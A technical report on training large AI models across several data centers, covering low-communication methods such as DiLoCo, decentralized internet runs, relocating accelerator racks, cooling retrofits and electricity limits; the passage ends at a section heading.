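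The test shows that a delay of 21 milliseconds need not slow training much. It is weaker evidence about bandwidth, because Nvidia did not publish the speed of the link or the batch size. The model was also easy to synchronize, because it uses all its parameters for every token and so does a lot of computing for each bit of gradient data. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the table would need slightly less computing per token but has 15 times as much gradient data.

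Google has used synchronous training at a much larger scale. For Gemini Ultra, it combined groups of 4,096 TPUs in several data centers, according to *Gemini* (2023). It split the model among the chips within each group and used data parallelism across groups. Google trained Gemini 2.5 similarly, on several groups of 8,960 newer TPUs in more than one data center.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 percent of time was productive in the Gemini 2.5 run and 97 percent in the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Both runs spanned several data centers and they used different chips, so the gap does not measure the time lost to distance between data centers.

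Those data centers may have been close together. Epoch AI estimated that Gemini 2.5 needed between 2 and 20 groups of TPUs and suspects these groups were in two to four neighboring buildings, possibly all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, the run took place at a single site under the definition Epoch AI uses for its list of data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has suggested that Google could also train one model across more distant sites by connecting those in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska. Columbus, Ohio, and Omaha, Nebraska, are about 1,100 kilometers apart.

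*Multicluster training* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. It also quotes an OpenAI paper on power use that describes large jobs spanning several data centers on the same electrical grid. Neither statement gives a distance.

### What companies have announced

In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire. Some of the fiber was new, and Microsoft had bought the rest years earlier for other purposes. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company split the work between distant sites because of the land and power available at each. It describes sites in different states training one model together, but doesn't name any model that Microsoft or OpenAI had trained this way. Mark Russinovich,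 the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet."

The Wisconsin site was still under construction at the time, and Microsoft did not finish its first data center there until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). A run that used the whole building together with Atlanta is unlikely to have begun before then.

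Microsoft also claims that the network can connect different generations of supercomputers, which a developer would need after a cutoff. That is plausible for data parallelism, but Microsoft has published no speed measurements for such a run. A developer can also use the network to assign reinforcement learning or the generation of training data to whichever site has free chips, since these tasks don't require the sites to stay synchronized.

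Microsoft also claims that the Fairwater network can support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, but training models that large would strain the bandwidth it has disclosed. At 400 Tbps, exchanging the gradients of a 100-trillion-parameter model would take four seconds. Microsoft would need very long training steps, a faster link or a method that synchronizes less often.

Google made similar announcements in 2026. Siman-Tov and Singh write that the company uses its Jupiter network to connect sites for very large training runs, but they do not identify any. Google Cloud says it can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, but it does not report a run of that size.

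At least one frontier model of 2026 was trained at a single site. OpenAI says in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. Epoch AI had expected developers to prefer large campuses as long as they could get enough power, because a single site is simpler to run. The lack of documented long-distance runs may therefore mean only that developers have not yet needed them.

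## Training with less communication between sites

Several sites can train one model over links hundreds of times slower than synchronous training needs if each site trains its own copy for many steps and then shares only the total change to that copy. In Google's tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters, dividing the training between two copies did not reduce quality. Dividing it among eight reduced a 2.4-billion-parameter model's quality about as much as cutting its compute by a fifth would. Nobody has published a frontier run of this kind. The largest training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth as much compute as the leading models of 2025.

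### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. One round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same model parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, with an ordinary optimizer and no contact with the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference is the total change over the H steps, called the outer gradient.
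4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the starting parameters. Every site copies the result and begins the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, it ends up below 0.92. Plain averaging performed poorly in the DiLoCo team's tests.

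In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronized every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training that used the same amount of text and synchronized at every step.

Synchronizing less often makes the trained model worse. When Douillard and colleagues raised the number of training steps between synchronizations (H) from 50 to 1,000, perplexity rose by 2.9 percent.

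### How much traffic remains

DiLoCo sends about as much data per synchronization as data parallelism, but only once every H steps:

average traffic = size of the parameters ÷ (H × step time)

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed between sites to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) with 20-second steps. To keep the chips computing half the time, data parallelism needed 324 Gbps. DiLoCo needed 49 Gbps when sites synchronized every 10 steps (H = 10), 4.3 Gbps at H = 100 and 1.7 Gbps at H = 300.

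The basic algorithm reduces the average traffic but not the peak, because all the parameters still cross the link at once while the chips wait. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), which tested a model with 600 million parameters, each exchange between two sites took 90 to 99 seconds across a 20-fold range of H, the number of training steps between exchanges. Training took up 95 percent of the time only at H = 1,000.

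A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them in turn while the chips keep training. With 24 fragments and H = 24, one fragment crosses the link at each step.

This would reduce the equipment needed to connect the two sites 1,100 kilometers apart in the previous section. Their 5-trillion-parameter model has 80 terabits of parameters in a 16-bit format, so each fragment would be 3.3 terabits. With 5.9-second steps, the link would carry an average of 0.57 Tbps in each direction, compared with the 285 Tbps that synchronous training requires. It would need one 800 Gbps channel instead of 360. The 24-trillion-parameter model on a million H100e would need 1.9 Tbps, or three channels instead of 1,150. A developer could find that many long-distance transceivers even if a cutoff had stopped their production.

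### Why separate copies learn less

Each copy trains on different text, so the copies drift apart between synchronizations. They may learn the same things separately, and some of their changes cancel out when averaged. Google's measurements show that these changes, called outer gradients, are nearly perpendicular between copies. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is 1/√M as long as each one, or about a third as long with eight copies.

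Charles and colleagues measured the cost by training models of many sizes, each with the same total amount of text however many copies shared it. The table shows how much higher the prediction error was than with data parallelism:

| Model (parameters) | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
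| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Prediction error falls slowly as compute grows, so these small differences in error correspond to much larger losses of compute. By the team's scaling law for data-parallel training, a 1.1 percent higher error is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute, and the 0.3 percent gap at 10 billion parameters to losing about 6 percent.

The gap is smaller for larger models, which is encouraging for frontier training, but most of the improvement came below 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, the gap was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent at 10 billion, so it may not keep shrinking.

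The outer optimizer also makes DiLoCo look better in comparisons with data parallelism. Charles and colleagues found that training a single copy of the model with the outer optimizer gave a lower error than data parallelism, so a developer with one large site could get that benefit too. Epoch AI compared eight copies with a single copy that used the outer optimizer, and estimated that dividing the work takes 1.5 times as much compute.

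Other researchers have found larger gaps. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), DiLoCo's final error was 2.9 percent higher than data parallelism's. Adjusting the time between synchronizations during the run reduced the gap to 2.2 percent and the number of synchronizations from 100 to 73. In the cross-facility experiment, quality was also worse for the same amount of text. Its two sites processed 55,000 tokens per second, compared with 192,000 in a centralized run.

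DiLoCo works with larger batches than data-parallel training does, so a developer with a very large pool could use more chips at once before reaching the critical batch size. In Charles and colleagues' fitted curves, the best total batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 times as large for DiLoCo with eight copies of the model as for data-parallel training.

DiLoCo and similar systems, like data parallelism, need a complete copy of the model at every site, as *FoMoE* (2026) points out. This is not a problem for a large data center, but it rules out small clusters when the model is very large.

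Some methods instead synchronize often but send less each time. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) sent only the fast-moving parts of the gradients and reached a similar error to full synchronization.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In ordinary DiLoCo, every site must finish its H steps before the next round can begin, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. Google DeepMind removed this requirement in April 2026 with *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and never waits for the others. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, merges their work.

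The team used 24 fragments, and the syncer merges one of them at each step. It needs reports from a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which the team usually set at one. If the syncer merged as soon as a single learner reported, it would often leave out the rest, so it also waits for a short grace window. The length of the window depends on the spare time available:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

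If each step takes six seconds, reaching the quorum takes one second and synchronizing takes three, then eight seconds are spare. The syncer can use part of that time to include slower learners without making any learner wait. In most of the experiments, it could spend up to one step doing this.

The syncer then weights each learner's changes:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

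Both counts reset whenever the learner receives an updated fragment. Taking twice as many steps at the same batch size doubles a learner's weight, but doubling the batch size over the same number of steps quadruples it, because larger batches give less noisy gradients.

The learners' changes are nearly perpendicular, so simply averaging them would produce a smaller merged change as learners are added. To prevent this, the syncer averages the changes' lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 percent on text tasks and from 28.2 to 33.6 percent on image tasks.

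If a learner fails, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and continues. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy one while the others keep training.

### What Google measured and what it simulated

Google published its main results together, but some come from real training runs and others from simulations:

| Result | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism | Basis |
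|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centers | 0.84 Gbps | 198 Gbps | Simulated |
| Useful running time with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures | 88% | 58%, or 27% if it cannot continue with fewer chips | Simulated |
| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.1% | 64.4% | Measured |
| Speed of a 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions | About the same as at one site | More than 10 to 20 times slower | Measured |

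The 12-billion-parameter run is the best evidence that the method works over long distances. It had eight learners: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 Gbps. At that speed, sending all the model's parameters in a 16-bit format would take 38 to 96 seconds, while sending an average fragment would take 1.6 to 4 seconds. Synchronization consistently fit within one training step, so the chips did not have to wait.

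According to the announcement, the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That comparison used the same slow connections for both methods, and the paper calls it "somewhat contrived". With enough dedicated fiber, synchronous training loses only a few percent of its speed. The run therefore shows that a developer can train a model without such fiber, but not that the method is faster where the fiber exists. Google did not publish the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter model.

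In separate accuracy tests, a 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens, with simulated failures, averaged 69.8 percent on text tasks and 58.6 percent on image tasks. A data-parallel model trained without failures scored 70.1 and 58.7 percent. At 9 billion parameters, without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.2 points higher than data-parallel training on text and 0.9 points lower on images.

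For the failure tests, Google's team trained on thousands of real chips and simulated when parts of a much larger cluster would fail. They assumed that each chip would fail once a year. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU every 5.8 years, so Google's assumed failure rate is about six times as high.

The fairer comparison for Decoupled DiLoCo's 88 percent is 58 percent, the figure for data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips after a failure, as Google's own software for Gemini 2.5 can. The announcement instead uses 27 percent, the figure for a system that stops completely whenever a chip fails. In the simulation with 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo reached 98 percent and the data parallelism that can continue reached 88 percent. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of about 870,000 chips would have as many failures per hour as the simulated one. For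 a pool of that size, Decoupled DiLoCo might provide about 11 percent more useful time, which would offset part of what it loses in learning per token.

The bandwidth figure of 0.84 Gbps also depends on compressing the changes from 16 bits to 4. Without compression, the simulated requirement was 3.3 Gbps. Compressing to 4 bits raised the prediction error by only 0.09 percent, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

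### Mixing TPU generations

Google also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight learners, four using one TPU generation and four using another. The generations were probably v6e and v5p, as listed in the results caption and the announcement, although the paper's main text lists v5e and v5p. The team gave the learners different numbers of chips to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learners were still 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of artificial variation.

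When the syncer had to wait for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, that share rose to 100 percent, but accuracy fell from 54.4 to 51.4 percent on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 percent on images. Adding the grace window raised accuracy to 55.3 percent on text and 37.0 percent on images, with no loss of running time.

An 18 percent gap is small compared with the twofold or larger gaps between chip generations in many fleets. A developer could narrow the resulting gaps between learners by giving more chips to the learners with older ones. The chips within a learner still work synchronously, so each learner should have only one type of chip.

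Learners can also join for only part of a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four learners and added up to 12 more at intervals, to simulate chips becoming free at night. With the same total compute, this cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for data parallelism, and accuracy hardly changed. A company could borrow chips from other work this way when demand is low.

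### Training over the internet

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish between one organization that trains across its own distant sites and a community that pools its chips with no central coordinator. Pooling by a frontier developer is of the former kind, but community projects have tested the methods under much harder conditions:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Approximate compute |
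|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | GPUs on several continents | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant 72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 groups with eight Nvidia B200s each | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |

The hardware details for Covenant 72B come from Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). The compute figures for Covenant 72B and Pluralis-8B are based on the usual six operations per parameter per token.

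INTELLECT-1, by the startup Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with H = 100. Its participants trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven, so they spent 16 percent of their time on communication. Streaming could have let much of that communication happen during training.

Pluralis-8B shows how to include chips too small to hold a whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting the model into seven pipeline stages and compressing the data passed between them about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of pooled compute as a centralized H100 cluster would have. In smaller tests, the system tolerated a tenfold difference in hardware.

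Adding participants tends to reduce quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) extrapolated the trend in Charles and colleagues' data far beyond the eight copies it covered, and estimated that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralized run for the same result. The loss in quality also depends on how many others each copy exchanges data with. In *SPICE* (2026), going from 8 to 128 copies raised the prediction error by 10.3 percent when each copy exchanged data with four others, but by only 1.3 percent when each exchanged data with half of the others.

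Training runs over the internet are limited mainly by how much hardware they can gather. Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models of 2025, such as Grok 4. Compute for internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. A cutoff in chip supply would slow internet projects too, because they also need more chips to grow.

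Past projects suggest a limit to how much computing power volunteers could supply. The largest volunteer computing project to date is Folding@home, which simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, 4 percent of what 100,000 H100s could do in the same time. A frontier developer has far more to gain from its own data centers than from volunteers.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

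Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because the model's attempts at a problem do not depend on one another. A distant chip needs only a recent copy of the model to generate attempts, which it sends back as text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes. Only the central cluster that updates the model needs fast links between its chips.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the distant chips don't wait for each new version of the model. They typically use a version that is two to five updates old, which leaves time to send out the next. Older accelerators are also better suited to generating answers than to updating the model. Generation speed depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates, so their lower peak calculation speed matters less.

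Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralized run of this kind that Epoch AI found. More than 800 nodes generated attempts that were used to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as groups in which every attempt got the same score.

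At that ratio, a developer with 200,000 H100e in its central cluster could use another 800,000 H100e elsewhere. Chips beyond that would produce attempts faster than the cluster could train on them, unless the developer became more selective about which to keep. Attempts also become less useful if the distant chips fall too many updates behind, because they come from an earlier version of the model.

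The size of the model limits which sites can take part, because each needs enough memory to run the model and a link fast enough to receive new versions. Sending all the parameters of a 5-trillion-parameter model in a 16-bit format would take about four and a half hours at 5 Gbps, or 100 seconds over one 800 Gbps channel.

It is also unclear how much INTELLECT-2 gained from its training. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether the decentralized setup was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

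## Moving accelerators between data centers

Moving chips into one building avoids long-distance links, but the chips sit idle during the move. Relocating 100,000 H100e would probably take one to six months once the receiving site was ready. If two large sites already have good fiber between them, linking them lets the larger run start sooner than moving the chips would, and usually loses less compute over a single run. Moving suits small clusters that are hard to link. No company appears to have documented moving a large accelerator fleet, so the best evidence is equipment specifications and how long companies took to install new chips.

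### What would move

Servers with eight H100s hold them on a single baseboard, which weighs 24 kilograms according to Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*. A developer could move the boards alone if the receiving site had matching servers to put them in. Otherwise, it would in practice have to move whole servers, including their processors, power supplies and network cards.

The rack is the practical unit for moving the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's liquid-cooled system of 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *Hardware* describes 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. A tray cannot run outside such a rack because it depends on shared coolant pipes, copper NVLink cables and a bus bar, a metal conductor that supplies 50-volt direct current.

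| Unit | Chips | Compute (H100e) | Power | Weight | Main cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 8 | 10 kW | 130 kg | Air |
| Rack of four H100 servers | 32 | 32 | 41 kW | 680 kg | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 180 | 132 kW | 1,360 kg | Liquid |
| TPU v7 rack | 64 | 150 | About 107 kW | – | Liquid |
| Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 42 | About 56 kW | – | Air |

The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data center design guide (2023). Some manufacturers also sell liquid-cooled H100 servers, which are easier to place in newer buildings. HPE lists the NVL72's power, and TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives its weight. The newer GB300 version weighs about 1,500 kilograms when full of coolant.

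Google and Amazon publish far less than Nvidia about the weight and plumbing of their machines. The power figures for their chips are averages from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site has 125,600 TPUs on 210 megawatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment. Before its October expansion, New Carlisle had the equivalent of 686,000 H100s on 910 megawatts, which implies about 0.9 kilowatts per chip if all its chips were Trainium2.

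An H100's fastest links stay inside one server and an NVL72's stay inside one rack, so moving the whole server or rack preserves them. TPU racks are harder to separate because their fastest links run between racks through optical circuit switches. A full TPU v7 pod has 9,216 chips in 144 racks and would draw about 15 megawatts. An owner moving TPU racks would have to move the optical switches too, or add the racks to a pod of the same generation. The four servers in an UltraServer are joined by NeuronLink, so they have to move together.

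Newer hardware is also much easier to transport per unit of computing power. 100,000 H100e is equivalent to 12,500 H100 servers or about 550 NVL72 racks. On their pallets, the servers would weigh 2,400 tonnes and fill about 260 trucks if not stacked. The NVL72 racks would weigh about 750 tonnes.

### From the last job to the first new one

A training run can save its state and stop within minutes. Chips that serve users take longer to free, because the owner first has to shift the traffic to other sites. Meta had to do this when it cleared five working data centers for a new cluster. Its infrastructure chief, Yee Jiun Song, said it was "extremely expensive to take down data centers that are in production" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*).

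**Removing the coolant.** Air-cooled servers don't need this step. Nvidia warns, in its manual for a liquid-cooled network switch, against shipping the switch full and sealed, because the coolant expands as it warms and can damage the cooling parts. It recommends draining some of the coolant or connecting a hose that gives it room to expand. A partly drained switch can be shipped at −40 to 70 °C, but one with an expansion hose only at 5 to 60 °C. Nvidia also limits storage to 45 days. If the same limit applied to NVL72 racks, a developer could not store them for months while builders prepared the new hall.

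Lenovo's *Remove a manifold from the rack* describes a full disassembly, in which technicians pull out every tray, power shelf and cable cartridge, then blow compressed air through each main coolant pipe for about ten minutes. After draining a tray, they flush it with nitrogen, seal it under pressure and record the reading on a tag. A rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays, including the NVLink switch trays, so 550 racks have almost 15,000. At an assumed 20 minutes per tray, 50 technicians would need about two and a half weeks.

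That procedure is for replacing a pipe, and a mover could probably leave the trays in place. Lenovo assembles and tests its racks at the factory so that customers can install them directly.

**Shipping.** Road transport within one country should take only a few days. Getting the racks out of one building and into another may be harder. An NVL72 rack is about 2.5 meters tall and weighs about 3,000 pounds, so it needs high doors and strong floors all the way from the loading dock. Meta redesigned its loading docks, built robots and developed crate-free packaging to clear out racks that weighed a third as much.

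At the new site, workers fasten the racks to the floor, connect power and network cables, and refill the cooling loop. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* approve only certain coolants, so the new site must use one of them. Nvidia limits the optical cables between an H100 server and its first switch to 50 meters and recommends no more than 30, which restricts where the servers can go.

After installing the relocated machines, the owner checks them for leaks, brings their firmware and that of the machines already in the cluster to compatible versions, and registers the relocated hardware with the cluster's management software. The owner can run test jobs and return the chips to service only after these steps.

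There is little evidence about how much hardware a move would break. Lenovo advises customers to keep spare trays equal to 2 percent of an order, but that is for ordinary repairs. For 550 racks, 2 percent would be about 200 compute trays. After a cutoff, a developer without spares would have to take trays from other racks. TweakTown reported that early GB200 prototypes leaked at hoses and connectors. Manufacturers found the problem before mass production, but moving racks requires opening and closing the same kind of connections again.

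### How fast companies install chips

The fastest well-documented installation is xAI's first Colossus cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction at the former Electrolux factory to April 24, 2024. The site had 25,000 H100s running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2. The last 75,000 chips therefore came online in 22 days, or about 430 servers a day.

The second 100,000 chips took until mid-February 2025, a rate of about 75 servers a day. Power, construction and deliveries could all have caused the slower pace. At these two rates, a developer would need 29 to 168 days to bring 12,500 relocated servers online.

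Both rates count chips from when they started running, so crews may have installed some of the servers earlier. xAI's *Our gigafactory* reports that the first build took four months, though others had told the company to expect 24 months. Most owners would probably take longer than xAI did.

An individual chip can be idle for much less time than the whole project takes. If a crew removes servers only as fast as another crew can install them, most of the fleet keeps working while the rest is in transit. CoreWeave's installation times suggest that each chip would be out of use for a few weeks to three months.

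### H100 servers in a hall for liquid-cooled racks

After a cutoff, some halls designed for new liquid-cooled racks would stand empty because the racks never arrived. These halls would have plenty of power and strong floors, but air-cooled H100 servers could use only a small part of their cooling.

An NVL72 rack releases 115 of its 132 kilowatts of heat into liquid and only 17 into air. A position designed for it can therefore cool one air-cooled H100 server, while a standard rack holds four. In a reference design for a whole hall by Vertiv, a maker of power and cooling equipment, air removes 28 percent of the heat from 48 racks at 130 kilowatts and 48 supporting racks at 14 kilowatts.

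That comes to 1.9 megawatts of air cooling, enough for at most 190 H100 servers, which contain 1,500 chips. The same hall would hold GB200s equivalent to about 8,700 H100s, almost six times as much computing power. Better cooling would not close the gap, because even with four servers in each of the 96 racks, the hall would hold only 3,100 H100s.

To reach that number, the owner would have to remove another 2 megawatts of heat from the air. Rear-door heat exchangers could do this with the building's existing water supply. They replace the back door of a rack with a radiator that cools the air as it leaves. HPE sells them for racks the same height as the NVL72.

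The power connections also differ. An H100 server needs 200 to 240 volts, while HPE's connections for the NVL72 supply 400 or 480 volts in three phases. A 400-volt hall provides about 230 volts per phase, so new distribution units in the racks may be enough. A 480-volt hall provides 277 volts per phase, which is too high, so the owner would also need transformers.

### NVL72 racks in an air-cooled hall

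Meta has already solved most of this problem. Its traditional data centers have no water pipes for cooling servers, so it developed Catalina, a version of the NVL72 that works without them. Catalina is a row of six racks (Meta, 2025). The middle two hold the 72 GPUs and draw about 140 kilowatts, and the other four contain radiators and fans that transfer heat from the coolant to the room's air.

Catalina takes up six rack positions instead of one. It provides about 180 H100e in that space, compared with 192 H100e for six racks full of H100 servers, and draws little more than half of their 245 kilowatts. A hall that once held H100s could therefore hold almost the same compute in GB200s without more space or electricity.

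Older halls designed for ordinary servers have less cooling per rack. If a hall could remove 10 kilowatts per position, each Catalina unit would need the cooling of 14 positions. The owner would have to leave most of the hall's positions empty or add air conditioning.

*Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that Meta now has 83,000 GB200 GPUs in Catalina racks, spread over five 30-megawatt buildings. This is strong evidence that large numbers of Blackwell chips can run in buildings of a traditional size. But Meta designed these racks for its own halls, and a developer moving standard NVL72s would need separate cooling units.

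Several companies sell such units. QCT (2025) offers a free-standing rack that removes 75 kilowatts, so each NVL72 would need two. It keeps the coolant about 10 °C above room temperature, and since the NVL72 accepts coolant up to 45 °C, the room could be as warm as 35 °C. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) includes larger units of 180 and 240 kilowatts for buildings without a water supply. All of these units release the heat into the room, so the building's air cooling has to be able to remove it.

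For a permanent conversion, the owner can install water pipes, cooling towers or chillers, and coolant distribution units, which pass heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water. HPE's coolant distribution unit handles 1.3 megawatts and serves at most eight racks, so 550 racks would need about 70 units.

Power distribution would also have to change. HPE recommends supply lines that can carry 192 kilowatts per GB300 rack to cover short peaks, almost five times what a rack of four H100 servers draws. The bus bar moves with the rack, but the owner would have to replace the overhead busways that supply it or run several existing circuits to each position.

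The floor has to carry 1,360 to 1,500 kilograms on an area of 0.6 by 1.1 meters. That is at least twice the weight of a full H100 rack, and some raised floors would need reinforcement. A concrete slab would be less likely to need it, but an engineer would still have to check any elevators and ramps along the route.

### Where the retrofit parts come from

None of this equipment needs leading-edge chips, so its production could continue despite an export ban on accelerators or a halt at the foundries that make them. Vertiv and Supermicro are American, but QCT belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta, and TweakTown reported that cloud companies were turning to additional Taiwanese factories for hoses, connectors and other cooling parts. A conflict over Taiwan could therefore cause shortages of these small parts even if pumps and heat exchangers remained available.

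A developer who empties a site can also reuse its coolant distribution units, connectors and busways, which already fit the racks. Removing this equipment takes time and makes it hard for the old site to host liquid-cooled racks afterward, but the developer would avoid waiting for new deliveries.

### Have companies moved large fleets before?

The closest precedent is the cluster of 129,000 H100s that Meta built in five data centers it had cleared for the purpose. The company moved thousands of racks, quadrupled the networking in the buildings and dug trenches for cables between them, all "in a matter of months".

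The racks Meta removed had served users of its apps and were probably mostly ordinary servers, while the H100s were apparently new. The project therefore shows how quickly a company can clear and refit large buildings, which a developer might do after a cutoff to make room for relocated chips. It is weaker evidence of how well accelerators survive a move.

Epoch AI's estimate of the running compute at Colossus 1 falls from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, then returns to 276,000 in November. In its site notes, Epoch AI attributes the drop to cooling and power rather than to accelerators leaving the site. Satellite images from September showed that xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers while adding cooling towers, and that a third substation did not yet appear to be connected to the building.

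The dip therefore reflects a reduction in cooling or power, not the removal of chips. By February 2026, cooling towers had replaced all the chillers. If the estimates are right, about a quarter of the site's compute was unavailable for at least seven weeks, which suggests that a major cooling retrofit can take compute offline for weeks even when the chips stay in place.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, could later have combined its fleets, since both Colossus sites are in Memphis. Instead, it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists only B200 and B300 chips at the newer site, so there is no sign that the company moved its H100s there. But SpaceXAI could still buy new chips, and a company that couldn't buy them would have more reason to move old ones.

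### Moving compared with linking sites

The choice depends on how long the moved chips are idle and how much speed a link between the sites would cost. Moving catches up with linking after

break-even time = share of chips moved × idle time per chip ÷ share of speed lost by linking

Suppose a developer has two equal sites and moves all the chips from one to the other. The chips that stay behind can do other work in the meantime.

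| Idle time per moved chip | Link costs 5% of speed | Link costs 10% | Link costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5 months | 2.5 months | 5 weeks |
| One month | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Three months | 30 months | 15 months | 7.5 months |

Synchronous training over dedicated fiber between sites 1,100 kilometers apart would incur a loss of 5 percent. With that link available, moving chips to one site would make up for the computing time lost in the move within a nine-month run only if each moved chip were idle for less than four weeks. Retrofitting the receiving site could add to the loss from moving by interrupting chips already there.

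The calculation also leaves out the delay before the larger run can start. A developer who moves 100,000 H100e has to wait one to six months before all the chips can work together. Linked sites can start the run as soon as the fiber and transceivers are installed, and both sites can keep working in the meantime. A developer with two large sites would therefore usually do better to link them than to move the chips, as long as fiber is available on the route.

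Meta is building its Prometheus cluster from several existing data center buildings, weatherproof tents and nearby rented facilities. It is also adapting its software for training across distant sites.

A dedicated fiber route would be hard to justify for a small cluster, such as a site with only 8,000 H100s. But its 1,000 servers would fit in about 20 trucks, and at the two Colossus rates, a crew could bring them online in 3 to 14 days. If one large site had enough power and suitable cooling, a developer could gather a dozen such clusters there and then link that site to its other large ones.

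## Electricity supply for an enlarged cluster

A large site rarely has enough spare power to run another site's chips, and the power capacity that served those chips stays at their old site. In the United States, getting a much larger grid connection can take more than four years. The strongest argument for linking large sites instead of merging them is that each site can use the power it already has.

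A cutoff would also make growth in compute depend more on electricity. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the power needed has grown only 2.2-fold a year, because chips became more efficient and runs longer. Without new chips, the hardware would stop improving, and a run with three times as many chips of the same kind would need three times the power.

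### From the grid to the chip

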